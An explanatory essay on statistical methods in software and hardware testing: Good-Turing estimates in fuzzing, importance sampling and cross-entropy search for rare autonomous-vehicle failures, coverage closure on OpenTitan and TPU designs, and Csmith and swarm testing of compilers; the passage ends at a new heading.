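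Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, proved that the expected unseen share depends almost entirely on how many outcomes have occurred once, twice, three times and so on. An estimate that uses all these counts has almost no bias, but it varies too much from sample to sample to be useful. They then wrote a program that searches for estimators with a better balance between bias and variance. When there were at least as many samples as possible outcomes, the estimators it found beat the seventy-year-old Good-Turing formula in over 96% of runs, though their mean squared error was still about 80% of Good-Turing's.

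The estimate is unstable when there are few tests. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur only once (singletons), so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. The true value in their model of the example is 0.21, but one more singleton would have raised the estimate to 0.27. With no singletons it would have been zero, even though the language model could still give a new answer. Their correction moves the estimate towards 0.5 when much of the evidence comes from singletons.

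### Good-Turing in fuzzing

A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program many randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of rainforest insects, where each input is an insect and each path through the program's code is a species. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it was one every 15 minutes.

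Without the estimate, an engineer might look at the time since the last new path, which was misleading in both cases. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark, when discoveries were still frequent, and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, when they had become rare.

Böhme also uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash, because such a crash would be a new outcome. The rule of three gives a tighter bound for crashes alone. If AFL's inputs were independent, 124.8 million of them without a crash would put the chance below about 2.4 in 100 million with 95% confidence, roughly a thirtieth of the Good-Turing estimate at that point. Good-Turing is more useful for judging how much behaviour remains unseen, including behaviour that may be wrong without causing a crash.

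Estimating the total number of paths is harder. The Chao1 formula adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of paths already seen, where *f*₁ is the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Böhme's counts give a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 and discoveries had nearly stopped, so the first total was probably much too high and the second was certainly too low. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) doubt that the assumptions behind such totals, including independent inputs, are reasonable for real programs. They propose checking the formulas on artificial programs whose true totals are known.

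Good-Turing has another problem when each test covers many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored part of a program, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper's solution, which builds on earlier work by Ma and Chao, is to count the tests that cover at least one of these pieces. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

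Lee and Böhme, who presented the paper in April 2026, compared the two methods on eight widely used programs. For the database program SQLite, the chance of new coverage fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. An engineer waiting for that threshold would have stopped after 7 minutes using the new estimate and after nearly six hours using Good-Turing. The new method did little better on the image library libpng, where the two counts were almost the same. In a separate test on four programs with bugs, it still overestimated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of about 40 to 350, because most newly reached code contains no bug.

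Those tests used a fuzzer that drew its inputs from a fixed distribution. Most popular fuzzers adapt by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of a discovery keeps changing. For adaptive fuzzing, the new estimate was on average about 30 times too high. One older method's estimate was on average thousands of times too low. Underestimates are more dangerous because they could lead a team to stop testing too early.

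### The estimate describes only one generator

Even a perfect Good-Turing estimate applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. Böhme notes that his claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. In security, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate covers only attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. If a road generator could not produce standing water, the estimate would eventually fall close to zero even though no test had included a flood.

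A real example is the XML library libxml2, one of the eight programs that Lee and Böhme tested. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, one of its bugs appears only with an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte. Singletons among the small inputs therefore provide no information about that bug.

For the same reason, the estimate gives the chance of meeting something new in real use only if the generator matches real frequencies or engineers use weighting to correct for the difference.

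### Three gaps behind full coverage

Even at 100% functional coverage, the system may fail under a condition that nobody listed, in a bin that the tests have already hit, or in a way that the checker can't detect.

The list can omit a whole library. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, had covered about 60% of Poppler, the library that displays PDFs in the Linux document viewer Evince. But Evince also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, which OSS-Fuzz did not test. A researcher at GitHub found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre that let an attacker take over a computer when the user opened a malicious file. Covering all of Poppler would not have revealed it. The list can also omit the order of events. Ordinary code coverage records which steps ran but not their sequence, so a program that fails only when two plug-ins run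 in a particular order may reach full coverage in testing without failing.

A bin counts as covered after one hit, even if a bug affects only a few of the tests that fall into it. GitHub gives the example of a web-server function that ran 1,910 times without failing. It divides by 4,312 minus a user-supplied padding length, so it crashes when that length is 4,312. If the length were a uniformly random 32-bit number, 1,910 runs would have about one chance in 2.2 million of finding the bug, but an attacker can send the right value deliberately. More hits help with less extreme bugs. By the rule of three, about 300 hits give a 95% chance of revealing a bug that appears in 1% of a bin's tests. For bugs like the one in the web server, GitHub recommends dividing important variables into ranges and tracking which ranges the tests have reached. Someone still has to choose the variables, and a range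 that contains 4,312 may also contain thousands of harmless values, so a test can cover the range without triggering the crash.

The checker may also pass a wrong result. For example, a function that should remove the minus sign from a number might instead return every number unchanged, so −35 stays −35. Tests can run every line of this function without causing a crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss the mistake. A checker that requires the result to be zero or more will catch it at the first negative input. Even a good checker can miss a failure if the test ends too early. Fuzzers typically stop each run after 1 to 10 milliseconds, but GitHub describes a memory bug in Poppler that took 12 hours to trigger because a counter first had to go up more than four billion times.

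## Estimating the rate of a rare failure by oversampling it

A generated test that makes a car drive into deep water shows engineers that the car can fail, but not how often it will. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's terrain warning. Testers may find a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground at which the warning sounds too late. The authority that certifies the aircraft also needs to know how often that combination occurs in flight.

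The share of generated tests that fail depends on how the tests are generated, so it doesn't by itself give the failure rate in real use. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in front of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, and chose the errors in three ways while keeping the software the same. When they drew the errors at random from an assumed distribution, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. When a program trained to cause collisions chose the errors, the truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. When the errors came from a program designed to find varied and likely failures, it collided in 3.1% of runs.

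### The cost of plain simulation

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw tests at their natural frequencies and count the failures, which statisticians call Monte Carlo simulation. If each of *n* independent runs fails with probability *p*, the number of failures has an average of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimate:

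relative error = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, which contain about a hundred failures. A failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because the generator produces the dangerous conditions often, and the calculation corrects for this. Suppose a car drives into deep water exactly when the road is flooded and the car's camera is dirty. The road is flooded on one trip in 10,000, and the camera is dirty on one trip in 100. If the two are independent, the car fails on one trip in a million.

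If the generator now floods the road in half of the runs and independently dirties the camera in half, a quarter of the runs have both conditions and fail. Floods are 5,000 times as common as in real use and dirty cameras are 50 times as common, so the combination is 250,000 times as common. Each failure is therefore weighted by 1/250,000. Multiplying a quarter by this weight gives the true failure rate of one in a million.

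Each failing run gets a *weight*, which is the test's natural probability divided by its probability under the generator. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. If the generator draws a failing test *k* times as often as it occurs naturally, each of those runs gets a weight of 1/*k*, which offsets the oversampling on average.

All the failures in the example have the same weight, so only the share of runs that fail is uncertain. Substituting ¼ for *p* in the error formula gives √(3/*n*), which is 10% after 300 runs.

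An ideal generator would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would equal the failure rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly. But engineers would already have to know the failure rate to build such a generator.

### A cause that the generator never draws

Suppose the car also drives into floods when a lorry ahead hides the water, and that this happens with a clean camera on five trips in a million. The true failure rate is now six in a million. If the generator never puts a lorry in front of the car, a quarter of the runs still fail and each failure still counts as four in a million, so the estimate stays at one in a million, a sixth of the true rate.

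The computed error after 300 runs is still 10%, because it reflects only the variation among the runs the generator drew. After a million runs it would be about 0.2%, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

The same thing happens if the generator can draw the missing cause but hardly ever does. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a quantity that follows a bell curve and causes failures at both extremes, when the sampler concentrates on one of them. Suppose the system fails when the quantity is more than 4 standard deviations above its average or more than 3 below. If engineers centre the sampler on the upper limit, about 450 runs bring the computed error down to 10%. But the lower extreme accounts for nearly 98% of real failures, and the sampler reaches it only about once in 780 billion runs, so the estimate is about 44 times too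 low.

Engineers can check for missed causes by running some tests at natural frequencies. In the flood example, the estimate implies about one failure in a million such runs, but there would be about six. A million runs is a hundredth of the number needed for a plain estimate. The check fails, however, if the simulator has no lorries.

### Wrong natural frequencies

The natural frequencies affect the estimate only through the weights. Leaving the lorry aside, if floods occur on one trip in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the true rate is five in a million, but the simulated runs and the estimate stay the same. The assumption of independence can cause the same error. If spray from the water makes cameras dirty on one flooded trip in 20, the true rate is again five in a million. More runs won't correct either error, but engineers can correct both by recalculating the weights with better data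 on floods and cameras, without repeating the simulation.

Recorded traffic often contains too few dangerous moments to supply these frequencies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which describes a test for estimating a self-driving car's crash rate, uses crash statistics instead. Simulated drivers make human errors, and the method sets the probability of each error so that the simulation reproduces the observed frequency of each type of crash. It assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This is reasonable when one error is enough to cause a crash, but if a crash takes two independent errors, doubling the probability of both makes the crash four times as likely.

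Warner and colleagues also assumed a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring real ones. Their distribution represents the largest errors the truck's specification would allow. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but a failure rate calculated from it would be the rate for a truck whose sensors only just meet the specification.

### Why many settings make the weights unstable

A test's weight is the product of one factor for each setting that the generator draws at an unnatural frequency. Suppose the flood scenes have another 100 independent on/off settings that don't affect the failure. Each is naturally on half the time, but the generator turns it on 60% of the time. Each setting then multiplies the weight by 0.83 if it is on and by 1.25 if it is off. The estimate is still right on average, but a few tests with many settings off have very large weights and dominate it.

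With these 100 settings, reducing the error to 10% takes about 24,000 runs instead of 300. With 500 settings, it takes about 290 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many as plain simulation. The computed error can also be much smaller than the true error, because the runs with the largest weights are rare and may not have been sampled yet.

Engineers can reduce the variance of the estimate by leaving irrelevant settings at their natural frequencies, but they often don't know which settings are irrelevant. Liu and Feng write that the variance becomes so high in complex traffic that many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

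### The cross-entropy method

When engineers don't know which conditions cause failures, a program can search for them. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as the distance from the water at which the car stopped. The *cross-entropy method* uses this score to improve the generator in rounds:

1. Draw a few thousand tests, at natural frequencies in the first round and from the latest generator after that.
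2. Score the runs and select the worst 5 to 10%.
3. Weight the selected tests to correct for oversampling, and fit a new generator to them, for example by matching their average and spread.
4. Repeat until the selected tests are actual failures.
5. Draw a final batch from the latest generator and calculate the weighted estimate.

The name comes from step 3, which minimizes a measure of the mismatch between the new generator and an ideal one. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes an improved version that learns from all the runs instead of discarding most of them, and gives more weight to those closer to failure.

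*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) was an early large application to driving. The team simulated two kilometres of a Californian highway, where the car under test drove among five cars that imitated recorded human drivers. The search covered about 500 variables, including 404 that controlled how the other cars drove. The team limited how far the generator could move from natural traffic to keep the weights stable. The final generator tended to box the car in and made the vehicles behind it drive 20% faster. It produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain simulation.

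The saving was smaller than this suggests, because building the generator also took simulation runs. In one experiment, 100,000 runs with the generator put the rate of the rarest events at 19.8 in a million. The standard error was 8.9 in a million, compared with 14.1 for the same number of plain runs. But building the generator had already taken 500,000 runs, and plain simulation with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 6. The method did better on a camera-based driving system, where building the generator took only 20,000 runs. The standard error for the rarest events was 18 in a million after 50,000 runs, compared with 46 for plain simulation.

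O'Kelly and colleagues compared cross-entropy sampling with plain simulation at four danger thresholds for each of two driving systems. The cross-entropy estimate was lower in seven of the eight comparisons. In one, it was 1,080 in a million (standard error 95), while 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330 (standard error 32). The same runs count towards several thresholds, so the comparisons are not independent and the pattern could partly be chance. But we would also expect low estimates if the generator missed some kinds of dangerous event.

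### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. For the flood example, it could work as follows:

1. Draw scenes at natural frequencies and find the distance from the water within which the worst tenth of the cars stop, say 8 metres.
2. Make new scenes by applying small random changes to that worst tenth. Accept changes in line with the natural frequencies, and reject any that make the car stop more than 8 metres away.
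3. Find the distance for the worst tenth of the new scenes, say 5 metres. In natural traffic, the car stops within 5 metres in a tenth of a tenth of scenes, or one in 100.
4. Repeat until the car drives into the water, and multiply the shares together.

Six steps, each with a probability of one tenth, give a failure rate of one in a million. If all the runs were independent, 5,400 per step, or 32,400 in total, would estimate that rate with an error of about 10%. In practice it takes more runs, because each new scene resembles the one it came from. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies the method to instability in power grids.

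### Searches that settle on one kind of failure

The cross-entropy method and subset simulation build each round from the worst runs of the previous one. Suppose dirty cameras produce many near misses, while a lorry makes no difference until it is close enough to hide the water completely. The lorry scenes then drop out of the worst tenth early, and later rounds may never recover them.

In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) included a test on a model of two vibrating weights on springs, which fails in two separate regions, one about three times as likely as the other. They expanded the model to 100 variables and ran each method 100 times. They estimated the true failure rate from ten million plain runs as 24.8 in a million.

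| Method | Average estimate (per million) | Standard deviation between repeats, as a share of the average | Simulations per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved cross-entropy | 7.9 | 6% | 16,300 |
| Sequential importance sampling, a close relative of subset simulation | 21.0 | 310% | 10,000 |
| Niching importance sampling, their new method | 22.0 | 12% | 18,700 |

The cross-entropy estimates agreed closely with each other but were only a third of the true value. They were closer to the smaller region's probability than the larger one's, so the method probably tended to find only the smaller region. On another test function with 100 variables, its average estimate was less than a hundredth of the true value. Sequential importance sampling was nearly right on average, but its estimates varied so much that a single one would be almost useless. On a model of a car's suspension with only three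 variables and a failure rate of 1.3 in a million, it never found a failure in 100 attempts.

Agreement between repeated searches is therefore poor evidence that they have found everything. Kinnear and DiazDelaO could detect the errors only because their models were fast enough to run millions of times without oversampling.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO's own method starts with several searches and keeps each new one away from places that earlier ones explored. To decide whether two tests belong to the same region, the program tries the point halfway between them. If the midpoint is safer than both tests, the program treats their regions as separate. It then builds a generator that covers all the regions it found. In these experiments the program stopped looking after about ten starting points, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that the method will almost certainly underestimate the failure rate if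 the number of important regions exceeds that limit.

Other recent methods are also designed to keep the search broad. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) choose the intermediate steps so that the search keeps tests in several directions at once. Gao and Karniadakis mix in a distribution that produces extreme values more often, and reduce its share as the search proceeds.

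A large number of variables causes trouble even when there is only one kind of failure. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025) write in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* that the basic cross-entropy method works well up to about ten variables and then quickly gets worse. The weak point is step 3, where the program estimates how the selected tests spread out in every direction. For bell-curve generators, they prove that the number of runs needed for this estimate must grow faster than the number of variables, provided that the event being sampled does not become ever rarer as variables are added. If the generator's variance in some direction shrinks to half the natural value, the number of runs may have to grow with the square of the number of variables, and if it shrinks to a quarter, with the fourth power.

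In experiments with 100 and 334 variables, the basic method either did not converge or was wrong by nearly 100%. Adjusting the spread only in the direction of the average of the selected tests gave satisfactory results on two of the three problems.

### What a guarantee costs

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of runs. Its generator draws a fixed share of tests from the natural distribution, which limits the importance weights. If that share is half, no weight exceeds 2.

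In a braking simulation, the new bound approached the true failure rate much faster than the usual bound from plain simulation. The gain was small for a simulated drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the usual bound was 1.43%.

The method saves few runs when failures are very rare. With half the runs natural and 95% confidence, the formula adds at least 17/*n* to the estimate, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* after *n* natural runs without a failure. If engineers know nothing about how the system works, they can't avoid doing many natural runs. They need about 600,000 to rule out, with 95% confidence, an unknown cause of failure that occurs in five of every million runs.

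Knowledge of the system can reduce the amount of simulation needed. Arief and colleagues assume that making any input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. They can then draw a boundary around every possible failure and estimate the probability that an input falls inside it, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The assumption is plausible for water depth, since a car that drives into 40 centimetres of water by mistake would probably do the same at 50, but it is less plausible for speed if the car brakes differently on fast roads.

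Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, uses the program's code instead. It divides the possible inputs into regions and uses a solver to prove that the program always behaves correctly, or always fails, in as many regions as it can. It samples the others, and any region that it has neither solved nor sampled counts in full towards the error. In one example, the solver proves that a safety monitor works for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. DiSE then samples only the remaining 0.57%, where each run is 176 times as informative as an ordinary one. The error bounds remain valid even if engineers keep checking the result and stop as soon as it looks precise enough, unlike ordinary confidence intervals, because with those each check is another chance to stop at a misleading moment.

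DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether the rate of a rare overload was above or below a limit. When the rate was within 0.0005 of the limit, plain sampling had not decided after 200,000 runs. On 126 small programs from a software-checking competition, DiSE gave an exact answer for 59. However, plain sampling gave the narrower interval on 62 of the programs, and its median interval was also narrower. The competition does not specify how often each input occurs in use, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small numbers are more common than large ones. Even the exact answers hold only for the frequencies they assumed.

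## Experiments on chip designs and compilers

Engineers who want to find faults rather than estimate failure rates can steer tests towards whatever is still untested. Researchers have compared several ways of doing this on chip designs.

### Twenty more tests

In *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026) worked on two blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The AES block encrypts data with the AES standard, and the Entropy Source block supplies random bits. Both had mature constrained-random test setups, but 44 of the AES block's 271 coverage bins were still empty after 3,000 ordinary runs, and 202 of Entropy Source's 2,277 bins were still empty after 10,000.

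The team then compared three ways of using twenty more runs on each block. The first kept the same constraints and used new seeds.

For the other two, a program traced each empty bin back through the chip's code to the inputs that can affect it, and then to the test settings that control those inputs. This cut the number of settings to search from 44 to 28 for one AES bin, and from 63 to 16 for one Entropy Source bin. The second approach chose random values for the relevant settings.

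The third used *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computing resources. A statistical model uses earlier runs to predict how well an untried combination of settings will score, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program weighs the predicted score and the uncertainty to pick a combination, runs it, and updates the model. A run scored one point for filling the target bin and partial credit for signs of progress, such as meeting part of the bin's condition.

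| Bins | AES | Entropy Source |
|---|---|---|
| Empty after the ordinary runs | 44 | 202 |
| Filled by 20 more ordinary runs | 1 | 13 |
| Filled by 20 random runs over the relevant settings | 3 | 21 |
| Filled by 20 runs of Bayesian optimisation | 14 | 42 |
| Filled by a second stage of 20 optimised runs | 20 | 93 |
| Proved unreachable | 2 | 10 |
| Still empty after both optimised stages | 8 | 57 |

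Bayesian optimisation clearly did best per run, but its advantage in time is smaller. Twenty optimised AES runs took 78 minutes, about 49 of which were simulation. The optimiser also has to wait for each result before choosing the next test, while ordinary runs can be done in parallel.

Each figure comes from a single set of runs, and one looks surprisingly high. The twenty ordinary runs on Entropy Source filled 13 bins that had stayed empty for the previous 10,000 runs. Whatever a bin's probability per run, it has at most about a 0.07% chance of staying empty that long and then filling in the next twenty runs, so 2,277 bins should produce fewer than two new ones on average. Perhaps one lucky run filled a whole group of related bins, or the extra runs differed from the earlier ones. Either way, the exact ratios between the methods could change if somebody repeated the experiment.

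### Proving that a bin can't be filled

Before the second stage, Liu and colleagues used *formal verification*, which analyses a design by mathematical proof instead of running tests. The tool takes the design, the bin's condition and a set of rules about legal inputs, and searches for a sequence of inputs that leads to the condition. It found one for 22 of the 30 remaining AES bins and for 94 of the 160 remaining Entropy Source bins. It proved that 2 AES bins and 10 Entropy Source bins were unreachable, which left 6 and 56 unresolved. Finding no sequence within a limited number of clock cycles doesn't prove that a bin is unreachable, so the team kept the unresolved bins in the total.

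One AES bin required the simplest encryption mode and a 256-bit key delivered by other hardware instead of by software. This combination was rare only because of how the generator chose its settings, and none of the 3,000 ordinary runs had produced it. The formal tool took half a second to find a way to reach the bin in two clock cycles, and the optimiser filled it on the fifth run of the second stage.

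The formal tool may also rule out a reachable bin if it is over-constrained. Liu and colleagues checked for this by relaxing two groups of rules, and all 12 proofs still held.

In the second stage, the program sorted the reachable bins by whether they seemed to need an unusual combination of values or a long sequence of events, and explored more widely when searching for the long sequences. This stage brought the totals to 261 of 271 bins and 2,210 of 2,277. The search was targeting only 3 of the 20 new AES bins and 17 of the 93 new Entropy Source bins when they filled. The rest filled by accident because the tests stressed the whole block. The team didn't run the ordinary optimiser at this stage, so how much the sorting helped is unknown. Partial credit did seem to matter, because when the program scored only hits, the second stage filled 5 AES bins instead of 20 and 27 Entropy Source bins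 instead of 93.

Liu and colleagues removed only 12 bins from their totals, and also reported coverage with those bins included. Exclusions can have a much larger effect. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (Mohan, 2026) describes ARGUS, which uses a language model to write tests and excludes from the total whatever it proves unreachable. ARGUS measures *code coverage*, which a simulator computes from the design itself, for example by checking whether each line has run and each wire has switched between 0 and 1. On the core of OpenTitan's AES block, the tests reached 78.5% of 19,147 points. ARGUS excluded the other 4,120 and reported 100%. On one block of an AI chip, it excluded more than a third of the points.

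The exclusions may all be correct for the design as tested. But those on the AES core include wiring for masking, a defence against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Masking was off in the tested version, and a team that turned it on would have to test that wiring. A report of full coverage should therefore also give the number of exclusions and the configuration they apply to.

### Retuning the generator or selecting unusual tests

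A simple rule can work well if a bin depends directly on values the generator chooses. In *Adaptive Test Generation for Fast Functional Coverage Closure*, Nazi, Huang and colleagues describe a program that uses the test code to work out which random variables each condition depends on. After each run, it gives more weight to values that more of the uncovered conditions need.

The experiments used three designs from Google's AI chip, the TPU, with five random seeds each. The program reached full coverage of the three designs after an average of 66, 23 and 63 runs. Ordinary random testing took 340 runs on the first design and had not reached full coverage after 500 on the other two. Changing the weights at random was no better than leaving them alone. On Ibex, an open-source processor, the improvement was small, about 50 more conditions out of 4,942. Most of the conditions were about equally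 likely to begin with, so there was little skew to correct.

*NOVA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the constraint solver. NOVA gives each bit of a test its own probability of being 1 and sets the bits with probabilities furthest from 0.5 first, so that they influence the test most. Bayesian optimisation tunes these probabilities, which numbered 729 for one design. NOVA also selects which category of test to run next, based on the coverage each category has produced so far.

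The score for a rare bin stays at zero until a test fills it, which gives an optimiser little information. NOVA therefore groups related bins and counts how often tests hit the group. If a group has *g* bins and receives *r* hits spread evenly at random, the expected number of filled bins is *g*(1 − (1 − 1/*g*)^*r*). For example, 100 hits on 100 bins would fill about 63. The formula overestimates the number of filled bins if the hits are concentrated in a few of them. This happened when Peng and colleagues let the optimiser control the most influential variables in a design for serial communication, and coverage stalled at 19.3%. Coverage reached 89.7% when they left those variables out of the tuning.

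On five designs, NOVA reached its final coverage 1.43 to 2.82 times as fast as methods that used constraints written by engineers. It left some bins unfilled, with coverage of 98.3% on a timer but only 79.5% on one of the processors.

One of those rival methods was *novelty-based test selection*. Engineers generate many tests, which takes little computation, then simulate only the ones least like those already run. *Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (Zheng, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) used neural networks to measure how much tests differ. On a commercial signal-processing unit, the best version reached 99.5% coverage with 49% less simulation than random selection. The approach's weakness is that tests can look very different and still fill the same bins. On Ibex, the novelty-based method that Peng and colleagues tested kept selecting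 long tests of the processor's interrupts, which added little coverage.

### Language models that write tests

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, in this case higher coverage. Liu and colleagues point out that it often takes many simulations and a carefully designed reward, which makes it hard to use on the last few bins of a single design. Training one language model on many designs spreads that work across them.

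In *CovR*, Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026) trained a small model on 16,514 examples of designs with tests and explanations, then used reinforcement learning. Coverage accounted for 85% of the maximum reward, and the rest was for tests that ran and had the right format. Before this training, the model's first attempt achieved 67% of the attainable coverage on a set of mostly small designs. Training on the examples raised this to 78%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88%. On a harder set, the figures were 42%, 61% and 73%.

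Large general-purpose models can write tests without special training. Patel, Chhabria and Arora (2026), in *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification*, gave GPT-5.2 the tools to write tests, simulate them and read the coverage report, and ran it three times on each of 19 designs. It reached 100% coverage on the 13 easier designs and levelled off at 96% to 99% on the six harder ones. An expert who examined the remaining gaps found that about 90% needed either a multi-step exchange of signals in the right order or several parts of the chip to become active together. Roughly 7% were practically unreachable, for example because the code was dead or a signal was wired to a constant. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports a similar split for *Spec2Cov* (2026), which starts with constrained-random tests and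 then has a language model work on the gaps. Stronger models have come out since, so the plateau may now be higher.

In *UVMarvel*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared language models with a conventional optimiser on six industrial designs. On average, the optimiser raised code coverage by 6.66%. A language model given the whole design raised it by 3.35%, and one given only the code connected to each uncovered point raised it by 11.53%. In the OpenTitan experiment, random search over the relevant settings also beat ordinary runs, so in both cases it helped to trace what a bin depends on before trying to reach it.

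Many experiments with language models lack a comparison with random tests. In *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, Vedantam (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fill the last 3, 2 and 15 bins of three small designs, and it succeeded within eight attempts in all 12 logged runs. Vedantam acknowledges not trying random tests with new seeds on the same bins. A few hundred random runs, which take little compute, might have filled some of them too.

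### Have these tools reached wide use?

Hollander warned in the 2016 Foretellix post that many people had tried to build tools that raise coverage automatically, but few of the tools had reached widespread practical use. One reason was that the system under test could be anything. If it were a chess program, and one coverage bin required the test setup to beat it, the tool would have to learn to play better chess than the program to fill that bin.

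Recent papers suggest that the warning still largely holds. In November 2026, Mohan wrote that random testing quickly covers 80% to 85% of a typical design, and that engineers then need weeks to months of manual work to reach the required coverage. Peng and colleagues describe engineers adjusting distributions by trial and error. Liu and colleagues found no earlier system to compare with their own that came with a shared design, a list of bins and a working program. They didn't release their full program either, because it relies on local scripts and licensed tools.

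However, more of these methods now run on industrial designs. Mohan, who works at Google, tested ARGUS on part of an AI chip with 2,626 modules and reports deploying it, and Peng and colleagues built NOVA into a commercial simulator. Language models also weaken Hollander's argument, because they can read the specification of a design they have never seen. But the gaps that GPT-5.2 left are small versions of the chess problem, because filling them takes a series of correct steps in response to what the chip does.

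### Random programs for compilers

All these experiments measure success by coverage. Research on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, offers experiments that count bugs.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) presented Csmith, which generates random C programs. Its main constraint is that every program must have a single correct result. This is difficult because C leaves many operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, and a compiler may handle these in any way. Csmith tracks where pointers can point and wraps risky arithmetic in safety checks.

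Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared.

Over three years, researchers using Csmith reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This included CompCert, whose developers had mathematically proved that its core translates correctly. CompCert's errors were outside the proved part, and about six years of processor time found no mistranslation in the core. The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so it could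 not find bugs that depend on them.

### Why leaving features out widens coverage

*Swarm Testing* (Groce, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) limits random tests to a subset of features, instead of letting every test use every feature so that any combination can occur. The method tosses a coin for each feature, such as pointers or arrays, generates tests that use only the chosen ones, then draws a new subset and repeats. In a week of testing with Csmith, it found 42% more distinct ways to crash a collection of C compilers than Csmith's default settings did, even though Csmith's developers had tuned those settings by hand.

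One explanation is that some features suppress behaviour that others would trigger. A stack, for example, is a list in which "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the latest one. Suppose a stack has room for 32 items, and a bug appears when a program pushes a 33rd. If each test makes 100 calls, and each call is equally likely to be a push or a pop, the pops keep removing items and only about one test in 660 reaches the bug. If a coin toss decides whether a subset includes each feature, a quarter of the subsets contain push but not pop, and every test from those subsets reaches the bug.

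Including more features in a test of fixed length also means using each one less. A test of 100 calls spread over 20 functions makes about five calls to each, which may be too few to reach a fault that needs a dozen calls to the same function. If half of the functions are switched off, the others get about ten calls each, and if only a few are left on, each gets many more.

A subset may, however, lack a feature the bug needs. If a bug requires six particular features, only one subset in 64 contains them all. This is usually acceptable, because it makes such a bug at most 64 times rarer, while suppression can make a scenario thousands of times rarer or more. If the stack had room for 64 items, for instance, a test with equally likely pushes and pops would almost never overflow it, but the push-only tests still would every time.

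Road scenes could work the same way. If every generated street has working drains, water seldom gets deep enough to stop a car. A generator that sometimes leaves the drains out will produce more deep floods with the same rainfall.

### Do coverage gains predict bugs?

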